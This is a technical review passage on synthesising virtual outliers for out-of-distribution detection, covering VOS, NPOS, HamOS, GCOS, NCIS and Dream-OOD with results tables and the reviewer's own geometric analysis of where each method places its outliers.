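The network's features have many dimensions, so a virtual outlier, the least likely of 10,000 draws from a class's Gaussian, is hardly farther from the mean than any other draw. Du and colleagues illustrate VOS with Gaussian classes in a plane, where each class does look like a filled disc and the virtual outliers are isolated points well outside it.

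The following figures are a separate calculation, not a result from their paper. For a standard Gaussian in m dimensions, the squared distance from the mean is the sum of m squared coordinates. Each square averages 1, so the root-mean-square distance is √m. As m grows, random variations in the sum increasingly cancel, and the sum's typical relative deviation shrinks as √(2/m), from 100% in two dimensions to 4.4% in 1,024. The table shows the distance that one draw in 10,000 falls below and the distance that one in 10,000 exceeds, both as multiples of the root-mean-square distance.

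| Dimensions | 1 in 10,000 is nearer than | 1 in 10,000 is farther than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 3.03 |
| 128 | 0.77 | 1.24 |
| 1,024 | 0.92 | 1.08 |

For any other Gaussian, the same multiples apply to the Mahalanobis distance. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a WideResNet with 128-dimensional features, and the object detectors used 1,024 dimensions. In 1,024 dimensions, nearly all draws lie in a thin shell around the mean, and the virtual outliers are at its outer surface. The dense centre of the disc in the drawing corresponds to a region that contains almost no feature vectors.

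The small difference in distance also means a small difference in the logits, which are linear functions of the features. Suppose that a class's logit is 10 at the mean and 8 at the root-mean-square distance in some direction. At the 1-in-10,000 distance in the same direction, it would be 3.9 in two dimensions, 7.5 in 128 and 7.8 in 1,024. In the opposite direction, it would rise above 10. Because a Gaussian is symmetric, about half of a class's virtual outliers have a higher logit for that class than the mean does, even though VOS labels them as unfamiliar. If the features were exactlyGaussian, the energies of outliers and ID inputs would overlap heavily. Any clearer separation must come from differences between the real features and the fitted Gaussians.

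Sharing one covariance matrix across classes is also riskier in many dimensions than in a plane. If a class's features spread 10% more widely than Σ implies in every direction, its members in 1,024 dimensions typically lie at 1.10 times the root-mean-square distance. Most of them are then farther out than the virtual outliers, which lie at 1.08 times that distance. In a plane, the class would have to be about three times as wide as Σ implies before most of its members lay beyond the virtual outliers.

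When Du and colleagues raised t, the number of least likely draws they kept per class, from 1 to 10, AUROC fell from 83.4% to 74.3%. They treat a larger t as a looser density threshold. But in 1,024 dimensions, the tenth-farthest of 10,000 draws is still at about 1.07 times the root-mean-square distance, so raising t barely moved the outliers while giving ten times as many of them. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.vos*, which adapts the original code for CIFAR-10, the loss pools outliers and ID inputs in one batch, so ten times as many outliers have ten times as much weight relative to the ID inputs. If the object detector's code does the same, the added weight may explain the drop better than the threshold does.

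### Training without an image

A GAN image added to the training set affects every layer of a classifier because it passes through the whole network. A virtual outlier enters just before the final layer. The outlier half of the loss can therefore adjust the weights of the final layer, the class weights wₖ and the network φ, but not the backbone, which is the part of the network that turns an image into features.

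In pytorch-ood, the gradient also can't reach the backbone through the means and covariances used to sample the outliers, because the code stores the real features in the queues as plain numbers, detached from the computation that produced them. The ID half of the loss does train the backbone to give known objects low energy. Virtual outliers can influence the backbone only indirectly, by changing the final layer and φ, which changes the gradients from the ID examples.

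This limits what the model can learn from virtual outliers. If the backbone maps a moose and a horse to the same feature vector, everything computed from that vector will be the same for both animals, whatever outliers the final layer has trained on. To separate them, the backbone must respond to a visible difference such as antlers, but it can't learn to do so from a virtual outlier, which is sampled after the backbone and includes no image. The ID half of the loss also trains the backbone to lower the energy of horses, which may lower the energy of moose too, and there are no training images of moose to correct this.

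Some virtual outliers may also be feature vectors that no image could produce. If a network's features pass through a ReLU, they can't have negative entries, but a Gaussian draw can have many. Learning to reject such a vector is useful only if the effect extends to vectors that real images produce.

Outliers sampled at an earlier layer pass through more of the network. Du and colleagues tried sampling one layer earlier than usual, and FPR95 on COCO objects rose from 47.5% to 50.2% for PASCAL-VOC and from 44.3% to 49.7% for BDD-100k. They attribute this to the weaker separation of classes at earlier layers. Outliers sampled one layer earlier still bypass almost the entire backbone, so the test is little evidence of how useful an outlier image would be.

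### Detection results

For the main experiments, Du and colleagues trained object detectors on PASCAL-VOC and BDD-100k and tested them on images from COCO and OpenImages, a large collection of labelled photographs. They inspected the test images by hand to make sure none contained a known class. The baselines in the table include CSI, which trains the network partly on rotated images. Each cell gives the result for COCO, then for OpenImages.

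| Known classes | Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | Softmax score | 71.0 / 73.1 | 83.5 / 81.9 |
| PASCAL-VOC | Energy score | 56.9 / 58.7 | 83.7 / 83.0 |
| PASCAL-VOC | GAN samples | 60.9 / 60.0 | 83.7 / 82.7 |
| PASCAL-VOC | CSI | 59.9 / 57.4 | 81.8 / 83.0 |
| PASCAL-VOC | VOS | 47.5 / 51.3 | 88.7 / 85.2 |
| BDD-100k | Softmax score | 80.9 / 79.0 | 75.9 / 77.4 |
| BDD-100k | Energy score | 60.1 / 55.0 | 77.5 / 79.6 |
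| BDD-100k | GAN samples | 57.0 / 50.6 | 78.8 / 81.3 |
| BDD-100k | CSI | 47.1 / 37.1 | 84.1 / 88.0 |
| BDD-100k | VOS | 44.3 / 35.5 | 86.9 / 88.5 |

For PASCAL-VOC against COCO, VOS clearly improved on the energy score, reducing FPR95 from 56.89% to 47.53%, but the detector still accepted almost half of the unfamiliar objects. On BDD-100k, VOS was well ahead of the energy score but only slightly ahead of CSI. Its FPR95 was lower than CSI's by 2.8 and 1.5 percentage points in the two comparisons, and its standard deviations across three runs were 2.0 and 1.7. VOS also had a small advantage in mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and labels objects. It scored 31.3% on the known classes of BDD-100k, compared with 30.6% for CSI and 31.2% for an ordinary detector.

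With RegNet, a newer backbone, VOS reached 36.6% and 27.2% on BDD-100k. The baselines all used ResNet-50, so those figures reflect both VOS and a better network.

Both measures count only the objects that the detector finds, so a moose it draws no box around is missing from the results. After training on BDD-100k with VOS, the detector drew 25% more boxes on OOD images than an ordinary one and rejected 63% more OOD objects. The extra rejections therefore come partly from finding more objects.

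VOS also improved OOD detection for image classifiers, but by less. For a CIFAR-10 classifier based on WideResNet, the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 33.0% with the energy score to 24.9%, and AUROC rose from 91.9% to 94.1%. With DenseNet, FPR95 fell from 27.4% to 22.5% and AUROC rose from 94.5% to 95.3%. A post-hoc score based on Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features occur together, came close on FPR95 without retraining, with 27.3% on WideResNet and 23.1% on DenseNet. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 94.84% to 94.68%. Detection using GAN samples was worse than with the plain energy score on both networks, and its AUROC with DenseNet was 54.1%, close to chance.

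### The small gap to plain noise

Du and colleagues tested whether the choice of outliers matters by replacing those of VOS with several alternatives. The known classes came from PASCAL-VOC and the test objects from COCO. Without any training outliers, the energy score had an AUROC of 83.69%.

| Training outliers | AUROC | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | 88.70 | 48.9 |
| Gaussian noise in place of features | 85.98 | 48.5 |
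| GAN images | 83.67 | 48.5 |
| Boxes that the detector judges most likely to be background | 77.26 | 48.5 |
| ID features plus Gaussian noise | 68.02 | 48.7 |
| ID features plus trained noise | 66.67 | 48.6 |
| Random boxes without a known object | 66.03 | 48.5 |
| Mixed pixels of two objects (two settings) | 61.23 and 63.99 | 44.3 and 46.9 |
| All boxes without a known object | 63.45 | 48.1 |

VOS improved on the energy score by 5.0 percentage points. Gaussian noise, which requires no queues, class means or covariance matrix, improved on it by 2.3 points, almost half as much. A good part of the benefit therefore seems to come from training the final layer and φ on any vectors that differ from the ID features. Fitting a Gaussian to each class probably adds something, since the 2.7-point gap is more than twice the standard deviation of VOS across runs (1.2 points). But the comparison covers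 only one pair of datasets, and Du and colleagues report no spread for the noise.

They suggest that noise is too simple to shape the boundary as well as VOS does. The ablation can't confirm that the boundary is what matters, because it doesn't test training on ordinary draws from the fitted Gaussians. If ordinary draws worked as well as the least likely ones, the selection step would contribute nothing, even though VOS's claim to sample from the edge of the data rests on it. The small difference in distance in 1,024 dimensions makes this a real possibility.

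Outliers that resemble ID data did more harm than crude ones. Noisy copies of ID features lowered AUROC by over 15 points compared with using no outliers. Boxes without a known object often did even worse, and Du and colleagues explain that such boxes are too similar to the known objects. They do not give the scale of the added noise, which would help to interpret the result for noisy copies. If the noise had 0.42 times the features' standard deviation in every direction, the noisy copies would typically lie at 1.08 times the root-mean-square distance, as far out as the virtual outliers. With much weaker noise, they would be almost indistinguishable from ID features, and training would push the same region towards both labels.

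The comparison with image outliers is harder to interpret because the loss may also have changed. Du and colleagues state that all variants used the same loss, yet they also describe training the classifier to give GAN images and pixel mixtures nearly uniform class probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did. The poor results for pixel mixtures are easier to explain, since a blend of a dog and a sofa still shows both, and training on it teaches the classifier to be unsure about known objects. This may also be why mean average precision fell. Even with real outliers from OpenImages and the loss from outlier exposure, AUROC was only 90.18%, which leaves little room to improve on VOS in this test.

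### Later assessments

In his thesis, Du presents VOS as the foundation for his later methods and keeps its central claim that sampling features is more tractable than generating pixels. He also points out two limitations that the later methods address. The first is the Gaussian assumption, which Tao and colleagues removed by using a sampler that doesn't require the features to follow any particular distribution. The second is that feature-space synthesis "doesn't allow human-compatible interpretation like visual pixels". An engineer can see when a GAN image shows a known class, but can't inspect a virtual outlier this way because it is a feature vector.

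Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) argue in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* that a Gaussian is too simple for the shapes that features form, and that virtual outliers may overlap with normal data or fall in irrelevant regions. They plotted a network's features in two dimensions using UMAP, a technique designed to keep neighbouring points together. Some classes formed round clusters and others elongated ones, which is hard to reconcile with a single shared covariance matrix. The VOS outliers appeared around the edges of the clusters, including between classes. But UMAP does not preserve distances, so the plot can't show how far outside a cluster the outliers are.

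They also tested VOS on outliers closely related to the known classes, scoring the networks by energy both with and without it.

| Known images | Outliers | AUROC without VOS | AUROC with VOS | FPR95 without VOS | FPR95 with VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each in its own colour | The same digits in other colours | 85.60 | 94.71 | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Ten dog breeds | Five other breeds | 88.35 | 99.25 | 80.0 | 5.0 |
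| Intact industrial objects | Defective objects of the same kinds | 94.86 | 80.37 | 27.7 | 70.8 |
| Eyes graded for diabetic retinopathy | Eyes with other diseases | 69.74 | 70.52 | 81.5 | 80.0 |

VOS greatly improved detection on the dogs and the coloured digits, barely changed it on the eyes, and made it much worse on the industrial objects. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The dog test had only 100 ID images, so the five lowest-ranked ones set the FPR95 threshold. Karzanov and Detyniecki also report an AUROC of 58.4% for the largest logit on the dog breeds, far below the 88.35% for energy without VOS. With ten classes, energy and minus the largest logit can differ by at most 2.3, so the gap suggests the two results came from differently trained networks or different test procedures.

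The failure on industrial objects fits their criticism of the Gaussian model, but other explanations are possible. The training set had 1,319 images in seven classes, or fewer than 200 per class, which is very few for estimating the spread of the features. But the dog breeds had even fewer images per class, and VOS did well on them. The type of outlier may matter more. A scratched metal nut looks much like an intact one, so its features may lie well inside the cluster for that class, where training on outliers drawn from the edge would not teach the network to flag it.

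## What can replace the Gaussian assumption?

VOS places its outliers around an ellipsoid for each class, regardless of the shape the features form. Later methods still sample vectors in feature space but find the edge of the data in other ways, such as from the distances between individual training features or the directions in which a class varies little. Most of them also change the training loss, so it is hard to tell from their main results how much a better sampler helps.

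### Noise around isolated features

NPOS, the method of Tao and colleagues, aims to place outliers where the ID density is below their threshold β. It approximates rejection sampling, a technique that draws candidates from a convenient distribution and discards those that fail a condition. The exact version would work as follows:

1. Pick a training example at random and take its feature vector.
2. Add Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every coordinate.
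3. Keep the result if the estimated ID density there is below β.

The first two steps sample from a kernel density estimate, an average of small Gaussians centred on the individual training features. Unlike one large Gaussian, this average can fit a cluster of any shape. But if only 5% of the probability lies below β, step 3 discards 95% of the candidates.

NPOS avoids this waste by starting from features that are already isolated. It measures isolation by the k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) distance, which is the distance from a vector to the k-th closest stored feature of the same class. In each class it selects the features with the largest k-NN distances, draws many noisy candidates around each one, and keeps the candidate with the largest k-NN distance.

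Suppose a class has seven features in the shape of an L, at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), and k is 2. The second-nearest neighbour is 2 away for the tips, (3, 0) and (0, 3), and 1 away for all the other points, so NPOS starts from the tips. Suppose the noise around (3, 0) produces three candidates:

| Candidate | Distance to (3, 0) | Distance to (2, 0) | k-NN distance |
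|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (3, 1) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (4, 0) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

NPOS keeps (4, 0), just beyond the end of the arm.

A Gaussian fitted to the same seven points is centred at (0.86, 0.86), in the gap between the arms. It gives the empty point (1.5, 1.5) a higher density than the real features at the corner and the tips. The k-NN distance at (1.5, 1.5) is 1.58, larger than at five of the seven features, which correctly indicates a sparser region. But NPOS would rarely place an outlier there, because both tips are 2.1 away.

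The settings used in practice are much coarser than a 5% tail. For CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues stored 600 features per class, set k to 300 and started from the 200 most isolated features. A third of the stored features therefore counted as boundary points, and each distance was measured to the 300th nearest neighbor, halfway through the class. With k this large, the distance depends more on how far a feature lies from the bulk of its class than on how crowded its immediate surroundings are.

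They tried noise variances from 0.01 to 10 and found little effect except at the largest, where they suspect that the outliers overlap with ID data. That could happen in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions a random step is nearly perpendicular to the direction of any other feature, so larger noise almost always moves outliers farther from the data. A more likely cause is that very distant outliers are too easy to tell apart from ID features to teach the network much.

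Like VOS, NPOS trains a small network φ with a logistic loss, but φ receives the feature vector itself instead of its energy. NPOS also replaces the ordinary classification layer with a prototype for each class. The logits are the cosine similarities between an image's features and the prototypes, and training on them pulls each class into a compact cluster. At test time, NPOS scores an image by the maximum softmax probability computed from these similarities and doesn't use φ. The outliers therefore help only indirectly, by shaping φ, which in turn changes the features that the network learns for ID images.

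### Separating the sampler from the loss

For their main experiments, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last two blocks of the image encoder of CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with their captions. They used the text embedding of each class name as that class's prototype. The known classes were 100 randomly selected ImageNet classes (ImageNet-100), and the OOD images came from iNaturalist (plants), SUN and Places (scenes) and Textures. Besides the original VOS, they tested Gaussian outliers with the NPOS losses, and NPOS with cross-entropy on an ordinary classification layer. The table gives the average FPR95.

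| Classification loss | Gaussian outliers | NPOS outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 19.16 | 17.94 |
| Prototype loss | 15.08 | 5.76 |

With cross-entropy, changing the sampler lowers FPR95 by only 1.2 points, about the standard deviation of VOS across runs (1.1). With the prototype loss, it lowers FPR95 by 9.3 points. Of the total improvement of 13.4 points, 8.1 appear only when the new sampler and the new loss are used together. This makes sense if k-NN distances identify the edge of a class well only when the class forms a compact cluster. The comparison along the top row is less controlled because the original VOS also uses its own energy-based score.

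The prototype loss is not enough by itself. Tao and colleagues varied when they introduced the outliers during the 20-epoch training, and found results that attribute most of the gain in this experiment to the outliers. The FPR95 was 5.76% when the outliers started at epoch 10, 16.21% at epoch 15, and 32.68% at epoch 20, which leaves them almost no time to affect training. The energy score of an ordinary fine-tuned classifier gave 19.27%, and CLIP without any fine-tuning gave 24.72%.

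The exact size of the gap is less certain. The 5.76% figure is the best result from separate searches over the number of stored features, the number of candidates, the softmax temperature and the starting epoch. Five repeated runs averaged 7.43%, compared with 18.26% for VOS. In the main results, the VOS entry for Places repeats the one for SUN, and the VOS row averages 20.23% instead of the printed 19.16%. The gap is still large in the repeated runs.

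The effect of the number of candidates is harder to explain. Drawing 600 candidates around each starting point gave an FPR95 of 19.26%, 1,000 gave 5.76% and 1,400 gave 10.59%. In 512 dimensions, the longest of 1,000 random steps is typically less than 1% longer than the longest of 600, so the outliers can hardly have moved. Yet the result with 600 candidates is no better than that of VOS. Either these runs vary much more than the five repeats suggest, or the method is sensitive to something other than the distance of its outliers.

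On ImageNet-1K, which has ten times as many classes, Gaussian outliers with the prototype loss gave an FPR95 of 41.32% and NPOS gave 37.93%. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 91.19% and 91.22%. CLIP without fine-tuning had an FPR95 of 43.55% and an AUROC of 90.62%, so neither kind of outlier added much.

NPOS also did well on networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was 10.16%, against 27.88% for VOS. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 40.77% and 68.18%, although NPOS was far worse on the Places365 scenes, at 80.41% against 29.95%. None of these tests combined Gaussian outliers with the prototype loss, so they can't separate the effect of the sampler from that of the loss. The NPOS networks also trained for 500 epochs, while those for the post-hoc scores trained for 100.

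### Markov chains between classes

NPOS places its outliers close to existing features, so it may leave large empty regions unexplored. In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li and Zhang (2025) introduce HamOS, which starts in the space between two classes and moves through it in long steps. HamOS is a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each point depends only on the one before.

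HamOS adds a second output to the network that projects features onto a sphere of radius 1. For each pair of neighbouring classes u and v, it defines a target density on the sphere:

P(z) = ½ (dᵤ(z) + dᵥ(z))

where dᵤ(z) is the distance from z to its k-th nearest neighbour in class u. Points far from both classes have a higher P. Li and Zhang call this quantity "OOD-ness", but it is not an estimate of how likely unfamiliar inputs are, since it uses only ID features.

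The chain samples from P by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats z as the position of a moving particle. The particle has a potential energy U(z) = −log P(z), which is lower far from the classes, and a momentum q. Its total energy is H = U(z) + ½‖q‖². For each pair of classes, HamOS does the following:

1. Start at the midpoint of the two class centres, rescaled to lie on the sphere.
2. Draw a random momentum along the surface of the sphere.
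3. Follow the particle for several small steps. Each step adjusts the momentum by the gradient of U and moves the particle along a great circle.
4. Accept the new position with probability exp(H_before − H_after), or with certainty if the energy has fallen, provided that it also passes the rejection rule below. Otherwise, stay at the old position.
5. Return to step 2, for five rounds by default, and use the successive positions as outliers.

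A particle that exactly follows the equations of motion conserves its total energy, so HamOS accepts nearly every move, even long ones. An ordinary random walk has to take shorter steps to avoid frequent rejections.

The extra rejection rule is meant to keep outliers out of the known classes. HamOS estimates the density of each class with a kernel density estimate suited to the sphere, and computes the share s(z) that the densest class contributes to the sum over all classes. It accepts a point only if

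s(z) < exp(δ) × s(midpoint)

where δ is a margin. Because s is a share, it shows how clearly one class dominates at a point, and says nothing about how dense that class is there. At a midpoint where two classes are equally dense and the others negligible, s is ½. With δ above 0.69, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the rule can never reject anything. With a smaller δ, it can reject an empty spot merely because one class is closer than the rest.

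The target density probably has very little effect on the chain's path. Suppose the sphere has 128 dimensions and the two class centres are 90° apart. A random momentum then has a length of about 11, while the gradient of U at the midpoint has a length of at most about 1.3. Over one radian of travel, the gradient changes the particle's momentum by roughly 1%. The particle therefore follows an almost straight course in a random direction, which still leads away from both classes because most directions on such a sphere are nearly perpendicular to both centres. This rough calculation, which is not from the paper, suggests that the starting point and length of the chain do more than the density to determine where the outliers lie. Li and Zhang, however, regard the density as the pivotal component.

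Li and Zhang don't need the chain to converge to P, and convergence would be unhelpful. In the same example, P is only 1.85 times higher at a point perpendicular to both centres than at the midpoint. A converged chain would therefore sample from almost the entire sphere, most of which is far from every class.

The outlier loss is supposed to make these points unlikely members of every class. Under the printed formula, training minimises the average log probability over the classes. With two classes, this average is −0.69 for an even split and −2.31 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, so minimising it would favour confident predictions. The formula presumably lacks a minus sign.

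Li and Zhang fine-tuned pretrained ResNets for 20 epochs. The ID part of their loss includes CIDER, an existing method that pulls features towards their class prototype and pushes the prototypes apart. CIDER without outliers is therefore the closest control. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, averaged over the OOD test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 42.4 / 91.4 | 58.6 / 81.4 | 46.0 / 87.9 |
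| CIDER (no outliers) | 16.3 / 95.8 | 49.6 / 81.8 | 46.3 / 84.9 |
| NPOS | 14.4 / 96.6 | 51.4 / 81.0 | 50.4 / 83.5 |
| HamOS | 10.5 / 97.1 | 46.7 / 83.6 | 44.6 / 88.6 |

Compared with CIDER, HamOS lowers FPR95 by 5.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet-1K. These reductions may not come entirely from the outliers, because HamOS also trains an ordinary classification layer alongside the spherical embedding. Li and Zhang report larger improvements because they use relative reductions. For example, their 27.17% improvement over NPOS on CIFAR-10 is a reduction of 3.9 percentage points.

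NPOS was worse than CIDER on two of the three datasets. It was also worse than VOS on ImageNet-1K, although Tao and colleagues had found it better there. Its classification accuracy on ImageNet-1K was the lowest in the table, at 69.9% compared with 76.3% for VOS, so NPOS may have been poorly suited to this network or its settings.

The test-time score mattered more than the sampler. HamOS normally uses k-NN distance as its score. Replacing it with Scale, a post-hoc score that rescales the network's activations, reduced FPR95 on ImageNet-1K from 44.59% to 25.55%.

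### Steps along directions with little variation

The features of a class usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Karzanov and Detyniecki place outliers in the directions with little variation. Their method, GCOS, applies principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much the features vary along them. GCOS sets aside the leading directions, which together account for 90% of the variance, and steps away from the class mean μ along one of the others, or along their average:

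outlier = μ ± α v

where v is the direction and α determines the length of the step.

GCOS chooses α using an idea from conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds using held-out examples. At the start of each epoch, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance of each held-out feature from its class mean and finds the 95th and 99th percentiles for each class. A binary search then finds the two values of α that place an outlier at these distances, and GCOS draws α at random between them.

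In conformal prediction, a new ID example exceeds the 95th percentile about 5% of the time if it is exchangeable with the held-out examples. This guarantee doesn't hold during training, because the held-out examples influence a network that keeps changing. Karzanov and Detyniecki therefore call the percentiles a heuristic.

The rule sets the distance of the outliers but leaves them very unusual in one direction. The main experiments used a network with 128 features. If these were Gaussian, the percentiles of the squared distance would be about 155 and 168. An outlier along a single direction would need to be 12.5 to 13.0 standard deviations from the mean to reach them, whereas ID features are rarely more than 3 away in any one direction. Its overall distance would be only 1.10 to 1.15 times the root-mean-square distance of ID features, less than the 1.24 for VOS in 128 dimensions. A classifier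 can easily recognise such a point from that one direction, although its Mahalanobis distance is borderline.

GCOS also keeps part of the Gaussian assumption. It takes its percentiles from the data, but points at a fixed Mahalanobis distance from the mean still form an ellipsoid. For the L-shaped class, the low-variance direction runs diagonally through the mean. If the threshold is the distance of the tips, the features farthest from the mean, a step along this diagonal ends either at (1.86, 1.86), in the gap between the arms, or at (−0.15, −0.15), only 0.21 from the real feature at the corner.

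Karzanov and Detyniecki compared GCOS with VOS and with two methods that use a diffusion model to turn outliers into images, Dream-OOD and NCIS. They used the four tests on which VOS had given uneven results: coloured digits, dog breeds, industrial objects and retinal photographs. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

| Method | Digits | Dogs | Industrial objects | Eyes | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
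| VOS | 94.7 / 18.5 | 99.3 / 5.0 | 80.4 / 70.8 | 70.5 / 80.0 | 86.2 |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0 / 25.5 | 79.0 / 80.0 | 94.7 / 27.7 | 73.4 / 89.0 | 85.8 |
| NCIS | 96.7 / 24.5 | 99.4 / 10.0 | 96.5 / 3.1 | 75.3 / 85.5 | 92.0 |
| GCOS, main result | 99.5 / 1.0 | 99.6 / 0.0 | 95.6 / 23.1 | 79.2 / 73.0 | 93.5 |
| GCOS, mean of five runs | 92.9 / 23.5 | 97.4 / 24.0 | 98.7 / 3.1 | 76.6 / 80.0 | 91.4 |

GCOS ranks first on three of the four datasets in the main result, but its means over five runs are less favorable. Their average AUROC is slightly below that of NCIS, and GCOS falls behind VOS on the digits and the dogs. The paper reports no repeated runs for the other methods on these datasets, so it is unclear whether GCOS or NCIS is better. The improvement over VOS on industrial objects is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty.

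GCOS also has its own loss, which complicates the comparison with VOS. Karzanov and Detyniecki isolated the sampler by testing GCOS outliers with the VOS loss. AUROC rose from 70.5% to 80.1% on the eyes, barely changed on the dogs, and fell from 94.7% to 93.2% on the digits. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against CIFAR-100, the kind of near-OOD task GCOS is designed for, AUROC was 87.1% with Gaussian outliers, 83.6% with GCOS outliers, and 82.5% with GCOS outliers and the GCOS loss.

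As printed, the loss would give ID features high energy and outliers low energy, the reverse of VOS. If the code matches the formula, the detector has to treat high energy as a sign of ID data.

An additional experiment may show this reversal. Karzanov and Detyniecki replaced the energy score with a formal conformal test, which compares each input with a final set of held-out examples. On the dogs, its AUROC was 50.0% for two versions of GCOS and 2.4% for the version with the energy-based loss. They attribute the poor results to having too few held-out images, which makes the test coarse. Coarseness can explain the 50.0%, because tied scores give chance performance. But an AUROC of 2.4% means that the test separated the two groups almost perfectly in the wrong order, as would happen with a sign error.

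GCOS takes less compute than generating images, but it takes more as the number of classes grows. Finding the outliers for one training batch took 36 milliseconds with 10 classes and 3.8 seconds with 1,000.

### A curved edge from a normalizing flow

NCIS, which Doorenbos and colleagues introduced in 2024, models the shape of a class with a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network that maps a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, onto a complicated one. If f maps a feature x to its Gaussian code f(x), the density of x is

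log p(x) = log p_Gauss(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The last term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses space around x.

As Karzanov and Detyniecki describe it, NCIS works in the embedding space of a diffusion model and uses a volume-preserving flow conditioned on the class. Volume preservation makes the correction term zero, so a code that is unlikely under the Gaussian maps to an equally unlikely feature. The flow can bend a round cluster into a crescent, in which case unlikely codes map to points along the crescent's curved edge. It can't split a cluster into two separate pieces, because an invertible continuous map keeps connected regions connected. The codes are still Gaussian, so in many dimensions the least likely draws are barely farther from the center than the rest, as in VOS.

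### Where each method assumes novelty lies

These samplers rest on different assumptions about unfamiliar inputs. NPOS is most useful if a new class resembles the odd members of known classes, such as a crab that almost looks like another animal. HamOS suits a new class that combines traits of two known ones, such as a dog breed intermediate between two others. GCOS depends on unfamiliar inputs activating features that hardly vary within a known class. A scratch on a metal surface could plausibly do this, if the network has kept enough information to register the scratch. VOS and NCIS place outliers in all directions around each class, with an ellipsoidal edge in VOS and a curved one in NCIS.

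The ImageNet-1K results allow a partial check, because Li and Zhang used the same four kinds of OOD images as Tao and colleagues. The table gives FPR95.

| Network | Training outliers | Plants | SUN scenes | Places scenes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Gaussian, prototype loss | 29.0 | 36.9 | 38.4 | 61.0 |
| CLIP | NPOS | 16.6 | 43.8 | 45.3 | 46.1 |
| ResNet-50 | None (CIDER) | 31.0 | 53.7 | 57.9 | 42.6 |
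| ResNet-50 | VOS | 30.7 | 48.1 | 58.6 | 46.5 |
| ResNet-50 | NPOS | 34.6 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 41.4 |
| ResNet-50 | HamOS | 25.7 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 41.8 |

With both networks, Gaussian outliers did better than NPOS on scenes and worse on textures. On plants, the result depended on the network. Scene photographs often contain several known objects, which may place their features among the known clusters rather than beyond an isolated feature. But this explanation is doubtful, because HamOS, which starts between clusters, was also slightly worse than VOS on scenes. On Places, the ResNet-50 trained without outliers did best.

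## How do diffusion models produce images of unfamiliar things?

Dream-OOD and NCIS start with a vector from a low-density region of feature space, as VOS and NPOS do, but then use a diffusion model to turn it into an image. Engineers can inspect this image and use it to train the whole classifier, which they cannot do with a virtual outlier.

### Generating an image from noise and text

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Training mixes an image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

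xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × ε

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises, so xₜ changes from a nearly clean image into nearly pure noise. The network learns to predict ε from xₜ. Putting the predicted noise into the equation and solving for x₀ gives an estimate of the clean image. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise. It then estimates the clean image and mixes the estimate with slightly less noise than before, repeating these two steps perhaps 50 times.

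Most of the methods below use Stable Diffusion, which also takes a text prompt. Its developers trained it on about five billion captioned images from the web. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into vectors c, which the network receives together with xₜ. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt (∅), and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

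noise estimate = ε(xₜ, c) + β × [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

A larger β makes the image follow the prompt more closely. The prompt "A high-quality photo of a jellyfish" produces an image of a jellyfish, but no single prompt covers everything outside the known classes. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) add in *Dream the Impossible* that the most useful outliers lie at the edge of the known classes, and that people can hardly describe such things without having seen them. Their method, Dream-OOD, therefore changes only the vector that represents the class name in the prompt.

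### Dream-OOD

The features of an ordinary classifier mean nothing to Stable Diffusion, so Dream-OOD first trains an image encoder whose features resemble the vectors for the class names. If z is the encoder's output for an image, scaled to length 1, and T(y) is the vector for class y, the loss is

−log [ exp(T(y)·z / τ) / Σⱼ exp(T(yⱼ)·z / τ) ]

with the temperature τ set to 0.1. The text encoder stays fixed. With two classes, an image whose product T(y)·z is 0.6 for its own class and 0.3 for the other gets a probability of 95% for the right class. As with the NPOS prototypes, training gathers the images of each class around the vector for its name.

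The method then makes each outlier as follows:

1. Use the NPOS procedure to add noise to an isolated training feature and obtain a low-density vector v.
2. Rescale v to the length of the original class vector.
3. Replace the class vector in the prompt with v and run Stable Diffusion.

Du and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of 100 known classes. They then trained a new classifier on the real and generated images with the energy-based loss from VOS, and used the output of its small network φ as the OOD score.

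The noise variance controls how strange the images are. For ImageNet-100, Du and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 0.2 and found that 0.03 worked best. As the variance grew, pictures generated from jellyfish and ladybirds gradually stopped resembling those animals. At 0.2, the images were so far from the known classes that they no longer helped the classifier learn a tight boundary. Changing k between 100 and 500 made little difference.

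The values printed as variances fit the pictures much better if they are read as standard deviations. Stable Diffusion v1.4 represents each token of a prompt with 768 numbers. If 0.03 is the variance of the noise in each number, the noise is typically 4.8 times as long as the feature it is added to, and v points about 78° away from that feature. A variance of 0.2 gives almost the same angle, 85°, although the pictures at the two settings differ a great deal. If the values are standard deviations, the angles are 40° and 80°. These angles come from a separate calculation, not from the paper.

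### Ways of choosing the vector

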